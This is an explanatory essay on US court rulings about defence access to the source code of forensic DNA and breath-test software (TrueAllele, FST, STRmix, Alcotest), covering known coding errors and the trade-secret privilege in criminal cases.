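The Pennsylvania decision was *Commonwealth v. Foley*, the appeal of a state trooper convicted of murder. The Superior Court, the state's intermediate appeals court, held that scientists could validate a computerised process even if its source code was not public. It added that publication would harm the company commercially, and that two peer-reviewed studies already supported the program. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) points out that Perlin, the program's creator, was an author of both studies, a fact the Pennsylvania court had not mentioned.

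The reasoning in *Foley* also leaves a gap. A court can issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material and forbids them to pass it on. Harm from publication is a reason not to make a company publish its code, but a much weaker reason to stop one defence expert from reading it under such an order.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, the trial judge granted the defence access to TrueAllele's source code, but a California appeals court reversed the order in January 2015. The appeals court found that the defence expert already understood the method, and it thought that expert testimony and peer-reviewed studies gave the defence enough to assess the program's reliability. Cen and colleagues note that much of that evidence came from Perlin, the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it and was testifying for the prosecution. The defence therefore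 had to rely on Perlin's own account of the program to challenge his evidence.

*People v. Wakefield*, a New York case, also involved the right to confront witnesses. An intermediate appeals court held in 2019 that TrueAllele's report was a testimonial statement and that Perlin had made it. Since Perlin was available for cross-examination, the court found no violation. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, affirmed in April 2022.

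Treating the programmer as the witness gives a defendant someone to question, but only if the programmer comes to court. Even if Perlin testifies, a defense lawyer who asks him whether the code contains a mistake has little evidence to contradict his answer.

The Court of Appeals was stricter in *People v. Williams* (2020), an FST case decided two years before *Wakefield*. It warned lower courts against treating a string of earlier rulings as proof that a method is reliable, and required support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance". The New Jersey judges later raised the same concern about TrueAllele, writing that courts in California, Florida, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Tennessee had relied on *Foley* without further scrutiny, creating a "house of cards" of legal authority.

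In *State v. Simmer* (2019), the defence argued that nobody could properly test TrueAllele without independent access to its source code. The Nebraska Supreme Court declined to make such testing a condition of reliability under *Daubert*.

### United States v. Anderson

The most important federal ruling on access to TrueAllele's code came on 26 March 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Pennsylvania police had searched a house and found Hunter Anderson, who was on parole, in a bedroom with a bag that held a gun, two loaded magazines and his identity card. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether Anderson's was among it. Cybergenetics then ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele, which gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, meaning the data were that many times more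 probable if the DNA included Anderson's than if it included another white person's instead.

Anderson asked the trial judge, Matthew Brann, to exclude the result. After a two-day hearing with Perlin for the prosecution and two experts for the defence, Brann refused in *United States v. Anderson* (2023). Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal the ruling, and was sentenced to 78 months in prison.

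The defence had more material than most. It had the algorithm, meaning the mathematical procedure that the code carries out, and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. The government also offered the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university research laboratory. It handed over records of how Cybergenetics had tested the program's main components, and the results from five other programs the company had run on the same profiles.

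Judge Bove, writing for the Third Circuit, treated access to the code as part of the narrower question of whether someone could test TrueAllele by objective means. The court found that TrueAllele satisfied that part of *Daubert* because it could be run on samples from known people. Tests that others had already done, including 42 validation studies, strengthened the government's position. Since the defence could have run its own tests, the court saw no need to let it read the code as well.

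Anderson also argued that it was unfair to convict someone with a program that the defence could not inspect. Bove replied that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and that other rules protect fairness, including Rule 16 and the constitutional duty to disclose favourable evidence. But as Bove acknowledged, those duties apply only to the prosecution team, so they would not normally cover code held by Cybergenetics unless a court counted the company as part of that team. The remaining option is to subpoena the company, which the Third Circuit did not rule on. Under *Anderson*, then, the government can prove reliability without disclosing the code, but whether a defendant can get it some other way is still undecided.

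Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the source code of the other programs, which was readily accessible. This is a poor substitute, because a competitor's code shows little about faults in TrueAllele.

The dispute over error rates shows how hard it is to argue about code without seeing it. A defence expert testified that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines. Perlin has put TrueAllele's length at about 170,000 lines, which would imply roughly a thousand errors at that rate. Most of them might have no effect on a likelihood ratio. The court called the argument speculation because nobody had connected the average to TrueAllele. Perlin estimated the chance of a false match at this strength as about one in 146 trillion. Such an estimate assumes that the program works as intended, so it can't be used to rebut a claim that the program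 is faulty.

#### Who has to accept the method

Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele. The court held that this did not matter because the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. It worried that a rule requiring their acceptance would have no limit, since nearly every science now uses software. It also declined to exclude the result for failing to meet software-testing standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body.

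The choice of field strongly affects the outcome. Forensic DNA analysts can judge whether a statistical model suits the evidence, but it takes a software engineer to check that 170,000 lines of code carry out the model correctly. The court's concern about a limit is reasonable, but a judge could ask for software expertise only when a program interprets the evidence, as TrueAllele does, and not when it merely stores or displays the results.

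The Third Circuit relied mainly on *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) as precedent. In that case the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan and three other states, found STRmix reliable under *Daubert*, reversing a trial judge who had stressed that scientists consider review independent of the developers critical. Bove agreed with "substantially all" of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, including its view that publication in a peer-reviewed journal usually satisfies the peer-review factor on its own. Eight of TrueAllele's 42 validation studies were peer-reviewed, and Perlin co-wrote seven of those. The Third Circuit treated this as a subject for cross-examination at trial and reasoned that the relevant point was that the anonymous reviewers were independent. But reviewers read a manuscript and do not normally inspect the software. Anderson had also pleaded guilty, so no cross-examination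 at trial took place.

A Ninth Circuit panel had been more doubtful about STRmix in *United States v. Russell* (2024), a nonprecedential decision. The trial judge had admitted the program's result without a *Daubert* hearing, and the panel held that this error was not harmless, largely because of NIST's 2021 draft review of DNA mixtures. Bove answered that the final version had dropped one of the draft's concerns, the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. NIST did keep its finding that too little data is public for an outside assessment, but the court said *Daubert* has never required one.

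#### Rulings that cite one another

The Third Circuit cited several earlier rulings as evidence that the field accepts TrueAllele, including *United States v. Lockett*, a 2023 decision from Louisiana. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the judge in *Lockett* had relied on Brann's ruling in *Anderson*, the ruling the Third Circuit was reviewing. Two courts in Hawaii and one in New York had also relied on it. *Lockett* therefore added little evidence of scientific acceptance beyond the ruling it followed, though judges normally look to each other's rulings on legal questions, where consistency is useful.

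Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) states that higher courts have affirmed TrueAllele's reliability in all nine appellate decisions. That count excludes *Pickett*, in which the appeals court did not rule on the program's reliability because it thought the trial judge could not assess it without the source code.

Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Admissibility* lists one decision since *Anderson*, *State v. Black*, in which an Ohio judge admitted TrueAllele on 29 October 2026 after a *Daubert* hearing. As of November 2026, the company had recorded no further review of *Anderson*, although it records later petitions in other cases, such as those that the highest courts of Maryland and Louisiana turned down in 2025.

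### State v. Pickett

New Jersey's Appellate Division reached the opposite result on facts no more favourable to the defendant. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased the men and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks. They found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Conventional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask. Another sample from the mask and the samples from the guns were unsuitable for conventional methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask but did not link Ferrara to anything.

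No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the outside software it relied on, and records of its design, testing and faults. The defence supported the request with a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of STRmix and FST.

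#### The terms of inspection

Cybergenetics did not refuse outright. It offered an inspection, and the two sides spent months arguing over the conditions.

| Condition | Cybergenetics' first offer | Prosecutors' later offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever the company chose | The prosecutor's office | A separate computer supplied by the company |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | Supervision, with no copying or photographs | Confidentiality rules that bind everyone who sees the code |
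| Notes | Handwritten, and surrendered afterwards | Handwritten, and kept by the expert | Ordinary notes, excerpts and screenshots |
| Tools | Viewing only | Viewing only | Any software needed for the review |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million, plus wider liability | An automatic $1 million, even for negligence, and $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Both sides agreed to exclude anyone who worked for a competitor. Adams objected that he could not review the code rigorously without compiling and running it, and that a ban on email during the inspection would stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

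Perlin's declaration strengthened that objection. He argued that the code would be of no use to the defence, estimating that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that a visit with pen and paper would not allow a meaningful review. It compared the terms with a model order that a federal court in California uses for patent lawsuits. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine, even though the code in those cases is very valuable.

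The trial judge had denied the request in June 2020, noting that prosecutors were willing to let an expert view the code. By the time of the appeal, the state had conceded that disclosure would not prejudice its case. Its remaining argument was that the defence wanted proof of infallibility, while *Frye* requires only general acceptance. The state said Perlin's testimony, the validation studies and other courts' rulings had established that acceptance.

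#### Particularized need

The court set out a test in two steps. A party that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must first show that it is one, which Cybergenetics had done. The burden then shifts to the defendant to show a particularized need. A judge weighs four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the disclosure, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
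3. what means exist to protect the company's property, such as a protective order;
4. any other relevant facts of the case.

Defendants can fail to meet this burden. A year earlier, in *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms inside BULLETTRAX, which makes 3D images of bullets. It thought the order premature because the defence had put nothing concrete in the record to show why it needed them.

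Pickett met the burden with Adams's declaration, an itemised request, a workable protective order, and evidence of errors that reviewers found in comparable programs. The court was also bound by *State v. Chun* (2008), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breath-test machine to disclose its code.

The judges then found the existing evidence on TrueAllele insufficient. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had given professional guidance on the seventh. The court accepted that developers may properly test their own products, but thought a defendant facing prison was entitled to an evaluation by someone without a stake in the result. It also found that none of the studies had examined whether the source code carried out the published method.

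Under the fourth factor, the court noted that a blood test can check a breath-test reading, but nothing comparable exists for a likelihood ratio. It considered examining the code the closest available substitute. It also counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance mattered, while the Third Circuit later held the opposite in *Anderson*.

The Appellate Division sent the case back and told the trial court to order disclosure, then finish the *Frye* hearing. Prosecutors or the company could still limit who saw the code, but the terms had to permit a real review. Cybergenetics reports a motion for reconsideration on 16 February 2021, a protective order from the trial court on 1 March, and a motion for leave to appeal on 22 March. More than five years later, the company's list of admissibility decisions has no New Jersey entry, which suggests that the hearing never ended in a ruling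 admitting the evidence.

The ruling covers only novel software whose results an expert presents, and courts in other states do not have to follow it. Anderson had cited contrary decisions, but Bove dismissed them as non-binding and did not discuss them. Because New Jersey lies within the Third Circuit, two defendants in the same city may now face different rules. A state defendant can use *Pickett* to ask for TrueAllele's code, while a federal defendant must contend with *Anderson*.

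### United States v. Ellis

In *Ellis*, a federal judge in western Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, ordered in 2022 that defence experts be allowed to examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The case ended in a guilty plea. No appeals court reviewed the judge's decision, and no judge ruled on what the experts found.

One of those experts later testified for Anderson. Bove counted this against the defence because the expert had seen the code but did not name a fault in it to support the claim about average error rates. Anderson's lawyers also had not asked the court in *Ellis* to relax the protective order so that the expert could describe one.

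The second criticism is fair. The lawyers knew that the review had taken place, and asking to use its results would have been a small burden compared with demanding the entire code. But the court inferred too much about the code from the expert's silence. He had received less access than he wanted, and the order restricted what he could reveal. He would have given much the same testimony whether he had found nothing or had found something he could not disclose.

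A protective order protects the company, but it can also confine the results of a source code review to one case. If the defendant pleads guilty, the results may never become public, and the next defendant then cannot cite them the way Pickett cited the faults in FST.

### Can running a program replace reading its code?

*Anderson* and *Pickett* rest on different answers to this question, and each court was right about part of it.

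The defence can detect a fault by running the program without knowing where in the code it lies, and the results also include operators' mistakes. The main American working group on DNA methods calls for testing in its guidelines but does not require a review of the code. The New Jersey Appellate Division conceded that testing had first exposed the STRmix errors it cited. A lawyer with a few weeks and a small budget would probably learn more from running a hundred well-chosen test samples than from reading 170,000 lines of mathematical code.

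Tests are much less likely to catch rare faults. Suppose a programming mistake affects one sample in a thousand, perhaps because only an unusual combination of alleles triggers it. A study of 300 randomly chosen samples would have about a 74% chance of never triggering it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). To have a 95% chance of triggering it, testers would need about 3,000 samples. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who filed a brief in *Pickett*, argued that TrueAllele's behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next, so correct results on the samples in a study don't guarantee a correct result on a sample that differs from them.

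The 27,000 profiles in *Anderson* would have been a large test by these standards. If the defence had run every one and found no wrong answer, it could have concluded with 95% confidence, using a standard statistical rule, that the error rate for samples of the same kind was below about one in 9,000. That would be reassuring, but the limit is still far higher than one in 146 trillion.

A tester may also fail to recognise a wrong result. Suppose a fault turns a ratio of one thousand into one billion for a person who did contribute to the sample. A study that counts false inclusions and false exclusions would record a success, although the jury would hear a figure a million times too high. Calibration tests can detect exaggeration across many samples, but they cannot show that the figure in one case follows from the method the expert described. To check that, someone has to compare the code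 with the method, or write a separate program that uses the same method and compare the results.

The five other programs in *Anderson* were a partial check of this kind. They used different code and all supported the same conclusion as TrueAllele, so a programming mistake alone is unlikely to have produced a ratio in the trillions. It would have been better if someone other than Cybergenetics had run them. Still, given their agreement and the identity card in the bag, Anderson needed the code less than a defendant whose sample produces conflicting ratios.

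Reading the code has limits too, since Perlin estimated that it would take eight and a half years. Adams wanted to run the code, examine it with software, and check the developers' records for past faults, rather than read it from beginning to end. Those records matter because programs change. Upturn, an organisation that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. A change made after a study can introduce a fault that the study could not have found, and a log of changes helps an expert decide which parts to test.

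The most useful access would therefore let an expert both run the software and read its source code. Anderson's lawyers could run TrueAllele and see its log of changes, but could not read the code when a result seemed odd. The inspection offered to Pickett would have let Adams read the code without running it. With both, an expert can find a suspicious rule in the code, build a sample that triggers it, and measure how much the likelihood ratio changes.

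## What did outsiders find when they read the code?

The best-known discovery concerns FST, the DNA program written for New York City's medical examiner. For years the examiner's laboratory refused to show defence lawyers the code, calling it proprietary even though a public body owned it. The scientific panel that reviews DNA methods for New York State had not seen the code either when it voted unanimously in 2010 to recommend FST, ProPublica reported in 2017.

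### United States v. Johnson

In April 2015, police found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. His lawyers asked for FST's source code, and in June 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, which dates the order to July, reports that she considered the code relevant and admissible at least for a *Daubert* hearing. Her protective order barred the lawyers and their experts from sharing it.

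Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later sought TrueAllele's code for Corey Pickett, examined FST for the defence. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) reports that the defence analysts ran their copy of FST on some of the laboratory's validation samples and, for "pen B", got a different ratio from the one in the validation study. They traced the difference to a function that removed whole loci from the calculation.

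At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of FST's four reference populations. If any of the four totals reached 97%, the program dropped the locus without notifying the user. A mixture can reach that total when it contains most of the common alleles at a locus.

Dropping a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. Adams calculated that three of the dropped loci should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Dropping the first discards evidence in the suspect's favour and nearly doubles the overall ratio. Dropping either of the others lowers it. If all three belonged to one comparison, the program would report less than half the correct ratio, which would help the defendant.

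A comment in the code explained what the function did, but the laboratory's published method did not mention it. In a 2017 affidavit, Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, wrote that staff had found a mathematical problem soon after they began using FST on cases in 2011. They took the program offline and had parts of it rewritten. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, they then ran a "performance check" but no second full validation study, and did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. Lien said they had no need to, because the change did not affect the method. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) identifies the locus-dropping function as one of the 2011 changes. If so, the laboratory used a different program in criminal cases from the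 one it had validated, which would also explain the mismatch on pen B.

Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence against Johnson days before the hearing on whether to admit it, and no judge in his case ruled on what Adams had found. Johnson still pleaded guilty, and in August 2017 Judge Caproni sentenced him to 28 months in prison.

### How much did the dropped data matter?

The medical examiner's office called Adams's criticisms stylistic and said FST's calculations were reliable. It had announced in September 2016 that it would replace FST with STRmix from January 2017. The office attributed the change to new FBI standards, and its chief of laboratories compared the switch to trading in a pickup truck that "worked great" for a better one.

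ProPublica asked the city for the code in July 2017, and the city refused, citing the security of its computer systems. In September, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order. The laboratory did not oppose the request, and its lawyer said redactions in the experts' statements had worsened misunderstandings of the code. Caproni lifted the order in October, and ProPublica published the code.

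After the code was published, Matthews and colleagues, who included Adams and two public defenders, were able to measure the function's effect. They ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of them (24%).

The effect on the final ratios was much smaller. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures, the function moved 36 results into a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale. The researchers then compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. Of these 28,000 comparisons, 115 changed category. Five became false inclusions, in which the FST result wrongly supported the claim that the person had contributed.

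Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results against innocent people. Their graphs show that ratios for non-contributors tended to rise, but their table of results lists 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, because it removed about as many errors as it introduced. The study is strong evidence that the laboratory made an undisclosed change affecting a large share of samples, but weak evidence that the change made false inclusions more common. Buckleton and colleagues also thought the effect was small and found no systematic advantage for the prosecution. These findings don't show how many of the roughly 1,350 criminal cases in which the laboratory used FST would have come out differently.

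Some judges rejected FST without relying on the code. In a Brooklyn hearing that ran from 2012 to 2014, the defence had the laboratory's validation data, but Judge Mark Dwyer refused it access to the code. Bruce Budowle, who helped to design the FBI's DNA database, testified that FST wrongly treated all mixtures of the same size as if they were missing the same amount of information. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted to approve FST when he sat on the state panel, said he would now vote no. Dwyer excluded the results, as Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* recounts.

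New Jersey's Appellate Division went further in *State v. Rochat* (2022), reversing Daniel Rochat's convictions over the killing of Barbara Vernieri and ordering a new trial. The New York laboratory had tested swabs from a sink using both FST and a technique for very small DNA samples. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court held that the state had not clearly established that either method was generally accepted, and that admitting the results was not a harmless error. The defence had cited faults in the source code, but the court ruled on the methods as a whole and did not find that a dropped locus had produced a wrong ratio.

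### The errors in STRmix

STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York, has had errors too. Its developers call them "miscodes" because they think "bug" makes a human mistake sound like an outside event. Their published list had 14 entries when Buckleton and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper. Laboratory users or the developers noticed three of the errors because a result looked odd, and found the other 11 by repeating STRmix's intermediate calculations separately and comparing the answers. One user, Steven Myers of the California Department of Justice, found three of those 11 by reproducing the calculations in a spreadsheet.

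In December 2014, analysts in Queensland, Australia, discovered the most disputed error when they noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether they ran an ordinary comparison or a database search. The fault appeared only in certain circumstances, and was more likely if the analyst assumed too many contributors. The developers had inadvertently encouraged this by suggesting that guessing too high was safer than guessing too low. They released a corrected version within two weeks.

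Queensland's laboratory identified 60 affected cases. According to Buckleton and colleagues, the ratio changed in 23 of them and stayed the same in 37. In an earlier statement, the developers instead counted 24 amended witness statements, some with the same ratio as before (STRmix, 2021). A reported ratio could stay the same if, for example, the original and corrected values were both above 100 billion, the highest figure Australian laboratories report. The developers also found 22 instances of the error in more than 20,000 cases from South Australia and New Zealand.

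Several groups that filed briefs in *Pickett* described the 60 cases as false or materially altered results. The evidence does not support that description for the 37 cases in which the ratio stayed the same. The developers say the changes in the other 23 were minor and that Queensland corrected every statement before the case reached court. But they did not have the Queensland figures when they wrote the 2022 paper, and relied on their own tests of ten other mixtures to show the size of the effect. Those tests support their account but do not establish how much the ratio changed in each of the 23.

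Some coding errors in this field have had large effects. The stutter error in EuroForMix, the open-source program that researchers compared with STRmix, led the program to report a likelihood ratio of about 0.02 for a person who had contributed to a four-person mixture. STRmix reported about 60 quintillion. When the researchers reran 13 four-person mixtures on the corrected version of EuroForMix, the ratio changed by a factor of more than 1,000 for 9 of 52 contributors and 718 of 3,198 non-contributors.

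### Does testing find more than reading?

Buckleton and colleagues argue that code review alone is a poor way to find errors. They describe 18 errors in four DNA programs and say that testing or use revealed all of them. Outsiders had inspected STRmix's code three times under confidentiality agreements and missed errors that its developers now know were present. Publishing code had not exposed every error either. STRmix's developers found two errors in Lab Retriever, another open-source program, with about the simplest test possible, a clean sample from one person. They also struggled to see the EuroForMix error in the code even after the program's author showed them where to look.

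This is good evidence that testing finds faults that a short code review misses. It is weaker evidence of how many faults a thorough review would find, because the outside reviewers had limited time and restricted access. The list also includes only errors that somebody noticed. Buckleton and colleagues thought the Queensland error was nearly impossible to detect from the output and likely to escape testing too. They suggest that EuroForMix's validation missed such a large error because nobody had run the relevant tests or looked closely enough at the results.

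In the FST discovery, a test showed that a ratio was wrong, and the code showed why. Buckleton and colleagues accept that a reader could have found the function directly, since the comment made its purpose clear. The defence could run the test only after it got the program through Caproni's order.

Defence experts usually want a more extensive check than a code review or a validation study. In software engineering, "verification" means checking that a program does what its written specification requires, and "validation" means checking that it meets the needs of the people it affects. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes how to do both. For the most critical software, it calls for testers who are independent of the developers in their technical work, management and funding.

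The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) argues for applying that standard to STRmix. Laboratories usually test the program on DNA samples without checking which parts of the code each sample exercises, so they cannot tell how much of the code remains untested. They also cannot easily spot a likelihood ratio that is plausible but wrong. According to the brief, laboratories and prosecutors choose the software but errors harm defendants, so those choosing it have less incentive to look for faults. The brief also says that verification and validation can take up to half of a software budget, far more than a public defender could spend on one case.

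These arguments identify a real gap in the evidence for STRmix. But a developer can skip a recommended process and still write correct code, so failure to meet IEEE 1012 does not show that any particular ratio is wrong.

### State v. Caneiro

A New Jersey court considered both sides of this argument in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in 2018. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix on the evidence. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test similar to *Daubert*, so the question was whether the program was reliable. The hearing took twelve days, with seven experts for the prosecution and five for the defence.

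Adams had three days in November 2022 to review the older version. He expected to run the program while reading its code, but he could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file. He therefore could not confirm that the laboratory had used the code he read. Adams said he had asked the developers' lawyer for help, but the judge found that he had not, and noted that another defence expert, Paul Martin, had solved a similar problem by contacting the developers.

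Martin looked at both versions but only "surfed across" most of the code, and he did not run it or search for bugs. He called the code professional and well written. In the older version, he found no tests of individual components and no safeguard against numbers too large for the space the program allotted them. The newer version had that safeguard. Adams declined to review the newer version because he thought courts were treating such limited inspections as proof of reliability.

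John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, testified that he had no evidence the software had ever produced a large false inclusion. He said public employees tested it separately from the programmers, and he accepted that its documentation needed improvement. The defence replied that his employer, a New Zealand government institute, had revenue targets and sold STRmix commercially. In its brief, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) relied on the amount of testing. By November 2024, 89 laboratory systems were using STRmix, and Buckleton said his team had run over nine billion comparisons with non-contributors and published more than 100 million of them. Even that much testing can miss a rare fault.

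In March 2025, Judge Marc Lemieux admitted the STRmix results in a 212-page ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). He found the program reliable in general and as both laboratories had used it. He gave Buckleton's evidence significant weight and Adams's minimal weight. Adams had suggested that earlier reviews revealed serious flaws that confidentiality agreements prevented him from describing. Lemieux held Adams's inability to reproduce those flaws against him. The Third Circuit later reasoned similarly about the defence expert in *Anderson*.

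Lemieux also gave minimal weight to the testimony of Mats Heimdahl, a software engineer who called STRmix "not ready for prime time". Heimdahl had based his criticism on the documentation without examining the program in depth. Cross-examination revealed that he had also relied on inaccurate newspaper accounts of errors in other cases.

The judge held that IEEE 1012 was voluntary and that STRmix was not safety-critical software, the category that includes aircraft controls. An autopilot failure may cause immediate harm, whereas the defence can question the expert who presents a DNA result to a jury, so people have a chance to catch a mistake before it leads to a conviction. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on someone in the courtroom being able to recognise a wrong ratio. Cross-examination is unlikely to expose one that looks plausible, and most defendants plead guilty without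 a trial.

Caneiro went to trial in January 2026. The jury deliberated for less than five hours and convicted him on every count (Lemieux, 2026, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*). His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the judge had shown hostility towards the defence in front of the jury. Lemieux denied the motion on 23 April 2026.

### Breath-test machines

Courts have dealt with source code for longer in drunk-driving cases. A breath-test machine estimates blood alcohol from a breath sample. Its software checks whether the sample is adequate and combines the measurements. A technician also needs to calibrate the machine by checking its readings against a known alcohol concentration. A machine with correct code can still give unreliable readings without proper calibration.

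In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine made by the German company Dräger. Software firms working for each side had examined the code. The defence's reviewers listed many faults and argued that the program fell short of industry standards. The court accepted the machine as reliable, subject to conditions, but ordered the correction of a programming error found through the review. The error could produce a wrong result only when a driver gave a third breath sample.

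A much larger problem in New Jersey involved calibration, not code. Prosecutors accused a state police sergeant of skipping a required temperature check while calibrating Alcotest machines and falsely certifying that he had done it. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without the check were inadmissible, which called 20,667 tests into question. Heimdahl had cited this episode as an example of a software problem, and the prosecution used that mistake against him in *Caneiro*.

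Minnesota drivers challenged the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, made by the Kentucky company CMI. In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the state Supreme Court allowed one defendant to seek the code because he had submitted evidence of what reviewing it could reveal, including faults found in New Jersey's machine, but refused another who had offered no such evidence. Minnesota had already sued CMI for access to the code in 2008, and a settlement reached after the ruling let defence experts inspect it under restrictions.

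After a joint hearing on which thousands of drunk-driving cases depended, a trial judge found the machine's alcohol readings reliable despite the faults the experts described. He was less confident about one version's reports that a driver had not blown enough air, which prosecutors could use as evidence of refusing the test. He ruled that those reports needed support from other evidence. The state Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2012.

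In Massachusetts, defence experts examined the code of a newer Dräger machine, the Alcotest 9510. In 2017, Judge Robert Brennan found that the machine was reliable but that the state's Office of Alcohol Testing had calibrated it for years without adequate written procedures. Later that year, defence lawyers learned that the office had withheld more than 400 records of failed calibrations, evidence about the machines' performance that nobody could have found by reading Dräger's code.

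In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court called the office's misconduct egregious. It excluded breath results produced by Alcotest 9510 machines between June 2011 and April 2019, and allowed people convicted with those results to ask to withdraw their guilty pleas or get new trials. About 27,000 people were potentially eligible. The court also allowed Lindsay Hallinan to withdraw her 2013 admission that there was enough evidence to convict her.

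## Should a trade secret be a reason to withhold evidence from a defendant?

Companies that refuse to show defence experts their code usually say it is a trade secret. Trade-secret law developed mainly to stop businesses from stealing from one another. *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) explains that the owner can sue anyone who gets the secret by "improper means", such as spying, theft or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A rival may lawfully develop the same thing independently or work it out by taking a product apart.

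Trade secret law has two main purposes. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court reasoned that without such law, companies would spend more on guarding their secrets, and small companies would struggle most with the cost. The law also encourages companies to invest in new products by making it harder for competitors to steal the results. Neither purpose requires secrecy from everyone, and many regulations already make companies disclose confidential information to the government or the public. Siems and colleagues also point out that an expert who sees code because a judge ordered it has not misappropriated anything.

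### A privilege and a protective order

A protective order limits what the defence can do with confidential material, while a privilege lets the owner withhold it altogether. Lawyers have a similar privilege to refuse to reveal what a client said in confidence. The trade-secret privilege is weaker because a judge can override it if the other side shows enough need, but the defence has to show that need without having seen the secret.

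In *Chubbs*, an appeals court reversed an order giving the defence access to the code. According to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, the court raised the defence's burden from showing good cause to making "a particularized showing" that it needed the code. The defence's offer to accept a protective order was not enough. Martell Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

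### Wexler's argument against the privilege

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Courts could still issue protective orders, but an owner could not withhold relevant evidence from the defence because it is a trade secret.

She begins with the history, which the law professor Pamela Samuelson summarises in a review for Jotwell. Courts at first recognised no trade secret privilege because they considered the truth more important than a witness's commercial secrets. They first made exceptions to protect witnesses from incriminating themselves. In the early twentieth century, John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, argued for a privilege in civil lawsuits, and Judge Learned Hand opposed it. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, was divided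 but eventually adopted Wigmore's position for civil cases.

California extended its privilege to criminal cases in 1991, in order to keep secrets from becoming public during a trial, not to limit what defendants could learn. On Wexler's account, *Chubbs* in 2015 was the first appellate decision to use the privilege to stop a defendant from getting such information. (*Foley*, the Pennsylvania ruling of 2012, concerned whether TrueAllele's results were admissible.)

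This history is a good answer to the claim that the privilege is long established in criminal law. It is less useful in a state whose written rules already apply the privilege to criminal trials. At least 21 states have a trade-secret privilege in their evidence rules, and a trial judge cannot simply ignore a rule that covers the case. Wexler therefore asks legislatures to change the law and judges not to extend the privilege.

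She also argues that defendants are not business rivals. A software company that sues another might use the lawsuit to obtain the other's trade secrets. Neither a person accused of murder nor the defence lawyer is likely to start a DNA software company. The argument is weaker for expert witnesses, who may have worked for a competitor or may do so later. A court can exclude experts with such ties, as both sides agreed to do in *Pickett*.

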